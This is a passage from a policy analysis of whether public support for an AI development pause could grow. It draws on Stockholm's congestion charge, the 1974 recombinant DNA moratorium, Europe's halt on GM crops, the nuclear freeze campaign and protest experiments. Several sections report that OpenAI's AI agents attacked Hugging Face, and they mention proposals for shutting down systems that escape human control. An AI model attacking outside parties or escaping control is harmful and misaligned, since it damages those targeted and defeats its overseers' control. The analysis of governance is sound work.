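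These two explanations are compatible, and the surveys can't show how much each contributed. Eliasson reports that people in Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charge, had attitudes similar to those Stockholm residents held before the trial. Experience of the charge is therefore a likely cause of the change in Stockholm, though something else that happened only there could also have contributed.

People also forgot that they had changed their minds. The share who would vote yes rose by 19 points between 2005 and 2006, but in 2007 only 13% of people said they had become more positive during 2006. To find out whether a pause had changed opinion, pollsters would therefore have to survey people before it began.

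### Gothenburg and New York

Gothenburg introduced a congestion charge in January 2013, when 27% of residents supported it. Support rose, but in a September 2014 referendum 55% voted to abolish the charge. The vote was not binding, and politicians kept the charge. By March 2016, after the charge was increased to raise money, support was falling again. Gothenburg had less congestion than Stockholm, more people who depended on cars, and plans to spend much of the money on an unpopular rail tunnel. *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* also reports that support fell slightly after both cities revised their systems.

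New York began charging drivers to enter central Manhattan in January 2025. Within about two months, statewide opposition fell from 51% to 40% in Siena College polls, though 54% of city residents were still opposed in another poll (TollRoadsNews, *MTA Congestion Pricing Has Gained More Acceptance According To New Poll*, 2025). The improvement had stopped by the end of June, when voters across the state favored abolishing the toll by 44% to 37%, a wider margin than in May (Siena College, 2025).

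### Could an AI pause win people over in the same way?

An AI pause starts with more support than Stockholm's congestion charge had. Just before the trial, 34% backed the charge, while 48% and 68% of Americans backed a pause in two September 2026 polls. But support in Stockholm had fallen nine points as the trial approached. Eliasson cites a researcher who found the same pattern in other cities, where people liked the general idea until they saw the details. Support for a pause could also fall if Congress came close to passing one, because voters would then hear about prison terms, China and delayed medicines.

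The benefits of a pause would also be hard to see, unlike Stockholm's emptier roads, because nobody can see a catastrophe that didn't happen. This may matter less than it seems, because support in Stockholm rose even among people who noticed no benefit. People would notice that ChatGPT still worked, and those who had feared losing it might relax.

A bigger difference is that the charge raised money. Its former opponents accepted it partly because they could spend the proceeds on a road they wanted. A pause would raise no money, and the companies that lost from it would have more reason to end it as their spending commitments came due. Supporters could offer opponents something else, such as public money for medical research using existing models.

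A short trial followed by a vote might repeat some of Stockholm's success. The trial would limit the harm if the pause was a mistake, and a vote in favour would give it democratic approval. But Stockholm could judge its trial from a few months of traffic counts. A six-month pause would show whether businesses could cope, but it might not show whether AI had become safer. Eliasson also asks whether expecting voters to approve of a policy later justifies imposing it while they oppose it. A government could use that reasoning to defend almost any policy.

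### Fairness and effectiveness

Before a restriction takes effect, people have to judge it by what they expect from it. In 2022, the psychologist Magnus Bergquist and colleagues combined 89 datasets, covering 119,465 people in 33 countries, to find what predicts support for climate taxes and laws. The strongest of 15 predictors were believing that a policy was fair and believing that it would work. Knowledge about climate change was only weakly linked to support, and age, sex and other demographic factors had weak links or almost none.

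If AI is similar, teaching people more about the technology would do little to build support for a pause unless they also came to see the pause as fair and effective. A pause might seem unfair if it exempted the military or let the largest labs keep earning from their existing models while newcomers could not catch up. It might seem useless if Chinese labs kept developing AI.

But these are correlations, so they can't show that making a policy fairer would raise support for it. Someone who already dislikes a policy may call it unfair to justify that dislike. Eliasson cites a study in which people who expected to lose from road charges also rated them as less effective and more unfair. If people in the meta-analysis did the same, fairness and effectiveness would look more influential than they are.

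Experiments can separate what causes people to support a policy from how they justify their support. *The most important factor to gain support for climate policies*, a newsletter article, describes four later experiments in which Bergquist varied the cost, effectiveness and fairness of taxes on meat, plastic and carbon in the United States, Britain and India. The article concludes that fairness seems to matter most. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on an AI pause.

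### The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus could escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria.

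The letter had no legal force, but Berg later wrote that universities and companies all observed it. The burden fell mostly on the scientists themselves, whose experiments and publications were delayed. Few businesses depended on the work, and Genentech, the first major company built on the technique, was not founded until 1976. Scientists who ignored the request also risked their reputations and their public funding.

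The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975, around 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The scientists still ruled out the most dangerous experiments. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health turned the precautions into rules for research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms did not appear.

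The biologists called for restraint in their own field, as lab employees did when they asked for an option to slow AI in July 2026. Otherwise, the comparison is weak. The biologists stopped only a few kinds of experiment and could do other research in the meantime, while an AI lab would have to stop improving its main product. The biologists also had a practical way to restart safely. AI researchers have not agreed on an equivalent, so nobody can say what would end an AI pause as quickly.

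The moratorium also offers little evidence about how military rivals respond to restrictions. During the 1970s, the Soviet Union expanded a secret biological weapons programme that went on to use genetic engineering. Public scientists might keep a promise because they value their colleagues' respect, but a government seeking a weapon has no such reason.

### Europe's halt on genetically modified crops

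The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between late 1998 and May 2004, although it never passed a ban. The first shipments of these crops had reached Europe in 1996. Over the next three years, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their products, and in June 1999 five governments said they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing.

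Those five could stop new crops because each crop needed EU approval before anyone could sell it, so the halt lasted until someone could gather enough votes to approve one. In the United States, by contrast, a lab needs no permission to train an AI model, so training continues if Congress does nothing. The licensing system in the Sanders and Casar bill would reverse this default for releases by requiring permission first.

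The halt fell mostly on seed companies, North American farmers who exported to Europe, and the European farmers who wanted the seeds. Shoppers lost very little, since the crops made food only slightly cheaper. Few voters therefore had a reason to complain, which helped the halt last.

The halt ended because the EU adopted the labelling and tracing rules and because the United States, Canada and Argentina filed a trade complaint in 2003. The next year, the European Commission approved a modified sweetcorn for import. But European farming hardly changed. In 2018, EU farmers grew modified crops on about 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

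Europe's experience with genetically modified crops shows that a temporary halt can become the norm, and that governments can keep out a profitable technology when most consumers don't miss it. Biotech seed sales were already $2.3 billion in 1999. However, many people use AI every day and might want better versions. Europe could also keep these crops out of its own fields whatever American farmers did, but refusing to build a superintelligence could not protect it from one built elsewhere.

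### The nuclear freeze campaign

In 1980, the American arms researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Neither country would have to give up weapons it already had. Polls found large majorities in favour, and in 1982 voters backed the idea in nine of the ten states that held a statewide vote. These votes were advisory, unlike many of the 2026 measures on data centres.

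The House rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, then passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983, after members added a clause that would end a freeze if arms reductions didn't follow. The resolution was not binding, and the Senate set a similar one aside by 58 to 40 that October. President Reagan opposed a freeze because he thought it would preserve Soviet advantages, and he began putting new missiles in Europe that November.

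No halt ever began, so nobody experienced its harms. Weapons manufacturers and their workers would have lost contracts, and opponents argued that all Americans would have been less safe. The campaign faded after Reagan's re-election in 1984. In 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their short- and medium-range land-based missiles, going further than a freeze on those missiles would have. Historians disagree about how much the campaign contributed to the agreement.

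The nuclear freeze is politically the closest of the three cases to an AI pause. It was a simple proposal with broad support in polls, but it needed the agreement of a hostile president and a rival power. Support fell sharply when pollsters asked people to suppose that the Soviet Union could cheat or would come out ahead. Support for an AI pause might fall just as much if pollsters asked the same question about China.

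AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that could make a pause easier or harder. American satellites could photograph Soviet missile silos, while a data centre training a model looks like any other data centre. People had also seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas the worst predicted harms of AI have not happened. But private companies train the leading American models, so Congress could stop them by law even without Chinese agreement, whereas a similar law on nuclear weapons would have restrained the government itself.

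### Which features of AI rules gain support?

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report the largest experiment on the design of AI rules. They asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States to choose between pairs of proposals. They randomly varied whether a rule aimed at people's safety or at innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote it, and whether it was national or international.

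Safety mattered most. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, or about 56% of the time compared with 44%. That understates the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim and safety could not affect the choice. If *w* is how often the safety proposal won when the aims differed, then:

0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57*w* = 0.56, so *w* ≈ 0.61

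A proposal aimed at safety beat one aimed at innovation by about 61% to 39%. Who wrote the rules and whether they were international had about a quarter as much effect. Americans preferred government rules to company rules, but had no clear preference between national and international ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and their preference for safety was too small to distinguish from chance. Being on the left or the right made no difference to people's choices.

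None of the proposals was a pause or a ban, and none came with stated drawbacks. Someone who chose "safety" could have been thinking of product tests, so the result doesn't show support for halting training. Well-educated people with high incomes and professional jobs, a group that includes many legislators, also favoured safety less strongly than others did.

Battiston and colleagues varied a politician's message rather than the features of a rule. They showed some of their 11,418 respondents a fictional politician's statement about automation and AI. In the optimistic version, the politician promised to promote the technology, in the pessimistic version to protect workers from it, and in the balanced version to do both. Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0,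 while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

Wanting politicians to intervene did not always lead people to support particular restrictions. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for constraints on big technology companies. Support for a robot tax was higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one. A politician who makes people more worried about AI may therefore gain support for action in general but little for the action she prefers.

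The respondents could also sign a real petition. About 43% said they would, but only around 3% did. Of the roughly 340 people who signed, 52% chose the petition that combined promotion with protection, 36% chose the pessimistic one and 12% chose the optimistic one. This group is small and may be unlike everyone else, but the result suggests that people willing to act may prefer a restriction that comes with support for AI's benefits. A pause that explicitly protected existing medical and scientific uses might win more support than one presented as a defence against a dangerous technology.

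Researchers could test this with Lundgren and Tallberg's method. They could describe to each respondent pairs of pauses that differ in length, what would end them, whether other countries take part, the penalties, and whether medical research is exempt. Respondents could also choose mandatory standards or no new rules instead. Researchers would learn which features attract people who would otherwise prefer standards, but not how those people would feel after a year under a pause.

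## Do crises, protest and ambitious demands help or hurt?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. Within about ten weeks, members of Congress had proposed at least three bills in response, none of which has passed. No pollster seems to have asked the same question about a pause before and after the attack, so its effect on public support for a pause is unknown. Experiments on other causes show that disruptive protest usually reduces support for the protesters but can help more moderate groups. They provide weaker evidence that demanding a pause makes milder AI rules look reasonable.

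### Policy windows and fading attention

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that draws public and official attention to a problem. Some supporters of a pause, including Wesley Holliday, who helped propose the hardwired pause, think such an event could succeed where argument has failed. Two well-known accounts of politics explain how that could happen and why it often doesn't.

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He found that three processes usually run separately: officials notice problems, specialists work out proposals, and the public mood or the people in power change. A policy window is a short period in which advocates can bring all three together, so an advocate who starts drafting a bill after a crisis may finish too late. Windows close when people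 feel they have dealt with the problem, when an attempt to act fails, or when sympathetic officials leave. Kingdon also found that a crisis seldom puts a subject on the agenda by itself, and usually confirms a worry people already had.

*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, explains why public attention to a problem fades. At first only experts worry about it. Then an event alarms the public, who expect a quick solution. Enthusiasm drops as people learn what a solution would cost and who benefits from the present arrangement, and eventually another issue replaces it. Downs thought this pattern was most likely when a problem directly harms only a minority and comes from something that benefits many people. AI fits that description fairly well, since few people suffered from the attack on Hugging Face and many use chatbots every day. But Downs added that agencies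 and programmes created during the alarm often outlast it.

### Bills after the Hugging Face attack

The three bills were the AI Kill Switch Act, the Frontier Act, and the Sanders and Casar bill. Three is few compared with the well over a hundred AI bills that members of Congress introduced in 2023 and 2024. The bills' contents, such as the Kill Switch Act's shutdown requirement, show the link to the attack more clearly than their number does.

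The attack seems to have helped people promote proposals they had already prepared, as Kingdon's account would predict. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal cited hacking by AI agents in September to promote a bill from 2025, and a House plan from June already contained the Frontier Act's three-year limit on state rules.

The attack alone doesn't explain the rush of proposals in September. Most participants in Engagious's August focus groups had not heard of it. Attention in Washington grew after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and several lab leaders called for a slower pace. A legislator who acted that month could have been responding to the attack, the resignation or the lab leaders. The timing also differs from Downs's simple sequence, because attention increased about two months after the attack. Five months is too short to tell whether that attention will fade.

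Congress had a problem to solve and several proposals for solving it, but the political climate was unfavorable because Trump opposed new rules and the midterms were near. The Democratic majorities that take office in January will remove only some of these obstacles.

The White House had made its own largest change before the attack. In early June, it asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess new models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). After the attack, it added the voluntary accord with six companies, and Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

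Some of the labs' halts also followed incidents, though Amodei said Anthropic's postponement of its next model did not, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

### Did the attack change public opinion?

Pew, YouGov and AP-NORC all asked in 2026 whether AI was developing too fast, and they got similar results. This can't show that the attack had no effect, because they worded the question differently. To measure the effect, a pollster would need to ask the same question before and after the attack.

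In Gallup polls that repeated the same question, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026 (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). The article doesn't give the dates of the 2026 interviews, so the eight-point rise may have come before the attack.

Other answers in the same survey suggest a broader change of mood. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 73% to 79%, which a hacking incident is unlikely to explain. Adults under 30 changed most, with 47% saying AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. The national figure fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, so the 2026 rise may not last.

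The AI Policy Institute could provide a better test by repeating its June 2026 survey, run a few weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. If more people now chose the temporary ban over mandatory standards, opinion would have moved towards a halt, though the election campaign or later incidents could also have caused the shift.

### The November outages

From 12 November 2026, a series of outages affected air traffic control, banks, the National Security Agency and Microsoft's email. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights across the country for four and a half hours. Millions of people could notice these failures themselves, unlike the attack on Hugging Face.

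Whether AI played any part in the outages is disputed. *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the FAA, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase all gave other technical explanations. The headline goes further than the evidence in the article. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said "I believe that it's the SI", meaning super intelligence, but he was passing on the theory of a contact he would not name. In the same interview, he called the outages unrelated.

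The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) reports a more modest explanation. Two unnamed people said most of the outages appeared to come from efforts to patch software flaws rapidly with AI. If they are right, AI contributed by speeding up maintenance. That might justify rules on how companies update important systems, but it is a weak argument for halting the training of new models.

Trump said much the same about AI after the outages as he had before them. In mid-September, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He also blamed "negative forces" for exaggerated warnings (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). On 6 November, he said that only "foolish" leaders would refuse superintelligence (SI) (Raw Story, *Trump sneers at mass revolt over pet crusade*, 2026). Two weeks later, with the outages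 still in the news, he said, "Whoever wins SI wins. Remember that" (RedState, *Trump Has a Nasty Surprise for Big Tech*, 2026).

Trump had dismissed the outages, saying "Things like that happen. It's fine" (Khaleej Times' *Tech outage wave reaches US government; Trump says all is 'fine'*, 2026). At the same 20 November briefing where he talked about winning, he threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad (WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*). He wanted more data centres in the United States and warned that public opposition could put the country behind China.

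His officials were slightly more concerned. *JD Vance cancels NYC appearance as major outages hit US* (Castro, 2026) reports that Vance said the administration saw no crisis coming, then cancelled a public appearance the next day to attend meetings about the outages. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that organisations were patching and upgrading their systems at an increasing rate. He also linked the National Security Agency's outage to patches for a flaw found using AI, according to Khaleej Times. Neither he nor Vance suggested slowing AI development.

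Trump's allies pressed him mostly to explain what had happened. Hawley doubted that so many failures could be a coincidence. Karoline Leavitt, Trump's former press secretary, advised the White House to be transparent (Cooper, 2026, *Trump faces criticism as allies press the White House for answers*). Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, asked for a team of intelligence professionals to test the official explanation.

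Politicians also used the outages to promote different solutions. The White House asked Congress for money to modernise the FAA, The Straits Times reported in *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is 'fine'*. In Washington on 18 November, Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, presented an 85-page plan for regulating AI. He had commissioned it two months earlier, so it was ready when the outages made people anxious.

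Newsom's plan covers AI systems that build their own successors and considers a way to shut down systems that escape human control. It would also require companies to disclose loss-of-control risks, and it cites the Hugging Face attack as an example, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). The same week, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. A state can therefore act on an incident while Congress is deadlocked, though neither the plan as reported nor the lawsuit's allegations amount to a pause.

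On 3 December, the Trump administration and the companies in the September accord set dates for carrying it out. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and aimed to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The outages may have sped this up, but the companies had already agreed to the main commitments in September.

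### What experiments show about disruptive protest

The radical flank effect is how a movement's most extreme members affect support for its moderate members. The extreme members might make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or make the whole movement look bad.

*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) studied the second possibility in six experiments. Participants learned about movements that used either mild or extreme protest. The causes included animal rights and opposition to abortion, and the extreme tactics included blocking roads and vandalism. People supported a movement less when its tactics were extreme, and in five of the six experiments they also supported its central cause less. They saw extreme tactics as immoral and identified less with the protesters who used them.

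Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) then tested whether a radical group can help a moderate one. They ran two experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change. The moderate group gained support when a radical group in the same movement used tactics such as destroying property. The moderate group was always described the same way, but people saw the group as less radical by comparison and identified with it more. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

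The two papers are compatible, because a group that blocks a road can lose support while making another group more popular. Whether that helps the cause depends on what the second group asks for and whether people who like that group also support its policies.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest, looked for the same effect during a real protest campaign. In November 2022, the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. YouGov surveyed 1,415 people just before the protests and again afterwards. The share supporting Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

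The protests probably account for only part of that rise. On the survey's scales, average awareness of Just Stop Oil went up by 0.21 points, and each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth:

0.21 × 0.09 ≈ 0.019 points

Average support rose by 0.06 points, so even if greater awareness caused the extra support, it would explain only about a third of the increase.

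The survey had no comparison group of people who were unexposed to the protests, and the United Nations climate conference COP27 took place during the same fortnight. People who followed the news closely may have learned more about Just Stop Oil and also come to like environmental groups more because of the conference. Social Change Lab replies that awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies, though the conference might have increased both kinds of support. This is some evidence that the conference doesn't fully explain the result.

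But the same research is discouraging for campaigners who want a law, because people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil did not become more supportive of climate policies. If anything, the relationship was slightly negative, though this could have been due to chance. There were also weak signs of polarisation, as awareness was linked to lower support among people who identified little with Friends of the Earth.

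### Protest against AI companies

No one appears to have published a randomised trial of AI protests, which have been much smaller than climate protests. In 2025, activists in Britain, India and the San Francisco Bay Area went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligence. One of them, Michael Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he thought a one-day protest was too easy to ignore, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. The campaign group PauseAI forbids its members to break the law.

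Later that year, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from an activist said to belong to another group, Stop AI. Both groups condemned violence. The writer Anton Leicht had already warned that popular protest could make careful AI safety organisations look like the protesters' allies. Feinberg and colleagues' results suggest he has reason to worry about blockades and vandalism, though perhaps less about hunger strikes, which mainly harm the striker.

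Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab gave Transformer a more encouraging example. Insulate Britain blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better home insulation. The public disliked its tactics, and the group itself said it had failed, but moderate groups working on insulation gained influence. British energy prices were also rising sharply at the time, which would have made insulation more attractive even without the protests.

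A radical flank could work differently for AI because the public may not know which groups are moderate. In Britain, 87% of adults said they had heard of Just Stop Oil before the motorway protests, and Friends of the Earth had existed for decades. Someone who first hears of PauseAI and Stop AI after a violent incident may treat them as one movement. Support for a pause might grow if PauseAI looks moderate by comparison, but if people see PauseAI as the radical group, the organisations asking for audits might benefit instead.

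### Is a pause the wrong thing to ask for?

Some people who want AI development to slow down think a pause would be good policy but a poor demand to campaign on. They point out that residents who oppose new housing usually ask for environmental reviews, consultations and height limits rather than a ban on building. These requests sound reasonable and can still stop a project. Campaigners could likewise ask for a rule requiring companies to prove an advanced model safe before releasing it. If no company could do that, the rule would block releases without anyone having to argue for a "pause".

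The AI Policy Institute's polling gives them some support, since voters preferred mandatory standards to a temporary ban when offered both. If campaigners demand proof instead of a pause, companies also have to explain why they can't provide it, and campaigners don't have to explain what people would lose from a pause.

The comparison with housing is limited because builders are much less powerful than AI companies, and no rival country gains an advantage when a town refuses new flats. People who want a pause also fear that milder rules would persuade the public that government had dealt with the danger. In Kingdon's terms, the policy window would close with a law in place that still let labs build superintelligence.

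Others reply that an ambitious demand makes smaller ones look moderate. A common example is Extinction Rebellion, which demanded that Britain cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2025. In 2019, Parliament adopted a target of 2050. But in October 2018, about two weeks before Extinction Rebellion's public launch, the government had already asked its climate advisers to review its emissions target. The protests may have made the new target easier to pass, but they did not start the process.

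Simpson and colleagues' experiments don't support this reply either, because the moderate group gained support from another group's radical tactics but not from its radical agenda. A peaceful organisation that asks for a pause has a radical agenda but doesn't use radical tactics. Still, the experiments measured public support for groups, and legislators bargaining over a bill might respond differently.

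An older experiment on bargaining also suggests that ambitious demands can help. The psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1975) asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for an afternoon, and about one in six agreed. When the researchers first asked other students for two years of weekly volunteering, everyone refused, but half then agreed to the zoo trip. A second experiment found no such gain when a different person made the smaller request, so people seemed to be returning a concession. If legislators behave the same way, a group that asks for a pause and then settles for audits might do better than two groups that each make one of those requests.

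### What evidence would decide between them?

A survey experiment could compare these strategies directly by randomly assigning people to read one of three texts. The first would describe only a bill requiring audits. The second would add that another organisation wanted a pause. The third would describe a single organisation that had asked for a pause and then accepted audits as a compromise. Everyone would then rate their support for audits and for a pause.

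If the second text raised support for audits, the demand for a pause would be making audits look moderate. If it lowered support, the demand would be discrediting AI rules in general. The third text would show whether it helps for the same group to make the concession. The answers about a pause matter too, because a strategy that raises support for audits could still fail people who think audits are not enough.

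Legislators' responses would be more valuable than the public's. A group such as ControlAI could randomly choose which offices to ask first for a prohibition and which to ask only for binding regulation, then count how many legislators in each group co-sponsored a bill. ControlAI already uses one demand in Britain and the other in the United States, but differences between the two legislatures would distort any comparison. Experiments on legislators or the public could not show whether years of calling for a pause make it acceptable.

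### What the bills and votes of 2026 suggest

The data-centre votes are the best example of an ambitious demand becoming ordinary. Most Democrats reporters asked in late 2025 rejected Sanders's proposed moratorium on construction. Within a year, candidates from both parties were proposing state versions and voters were approving local restrictions. But towns had started passing temporary bans before Sanders's proposal, so he may have spread the idea or just recognised early what residents already wanted.

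None of the possible presidential candidates whom Axios contacted in August, however, endorsed Sanders's call for a halt to AI training. Congress has passed none of the milder bills, so the Sanders and Casar bill has not visibly helped them. It may have had no effect, or it may have made them more acceptable to members who never got a chance to vote.

The White House accord could count as a small success for the ambitious demand. Six companies signed it six days after Sanders introduced his bill in the Senate, and they may have preferred voluntary audits to the prison terms in the bill. But they also had other reasons to sign, including the Hugging Face attack and their own leaders' calls for a slower pace.

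Moderate demands have not persuaded Trump. The lab leaders who wrote in September calling for AI to be slowed down said they did not want to halt it, yet he dismissed their warnings. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* quotes his alternative, a "SMART PRESIDENT". Moderation may still help win over Republican senators, since Republicans have helped write some of the milder bills.

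Regulation can also come close to a pause. Amodei rejects a general pause, but the law he proposed in November would let regulators stop the training of models above certain levels of capability if safeguards were missing, even without an immediate danger, according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026). The Frontier Act sets a stricter condition for stopping training. Campaigners could therefore win regulators a strong power to halt training without asking for a pause by name, though regulators would still have to decide to use it.
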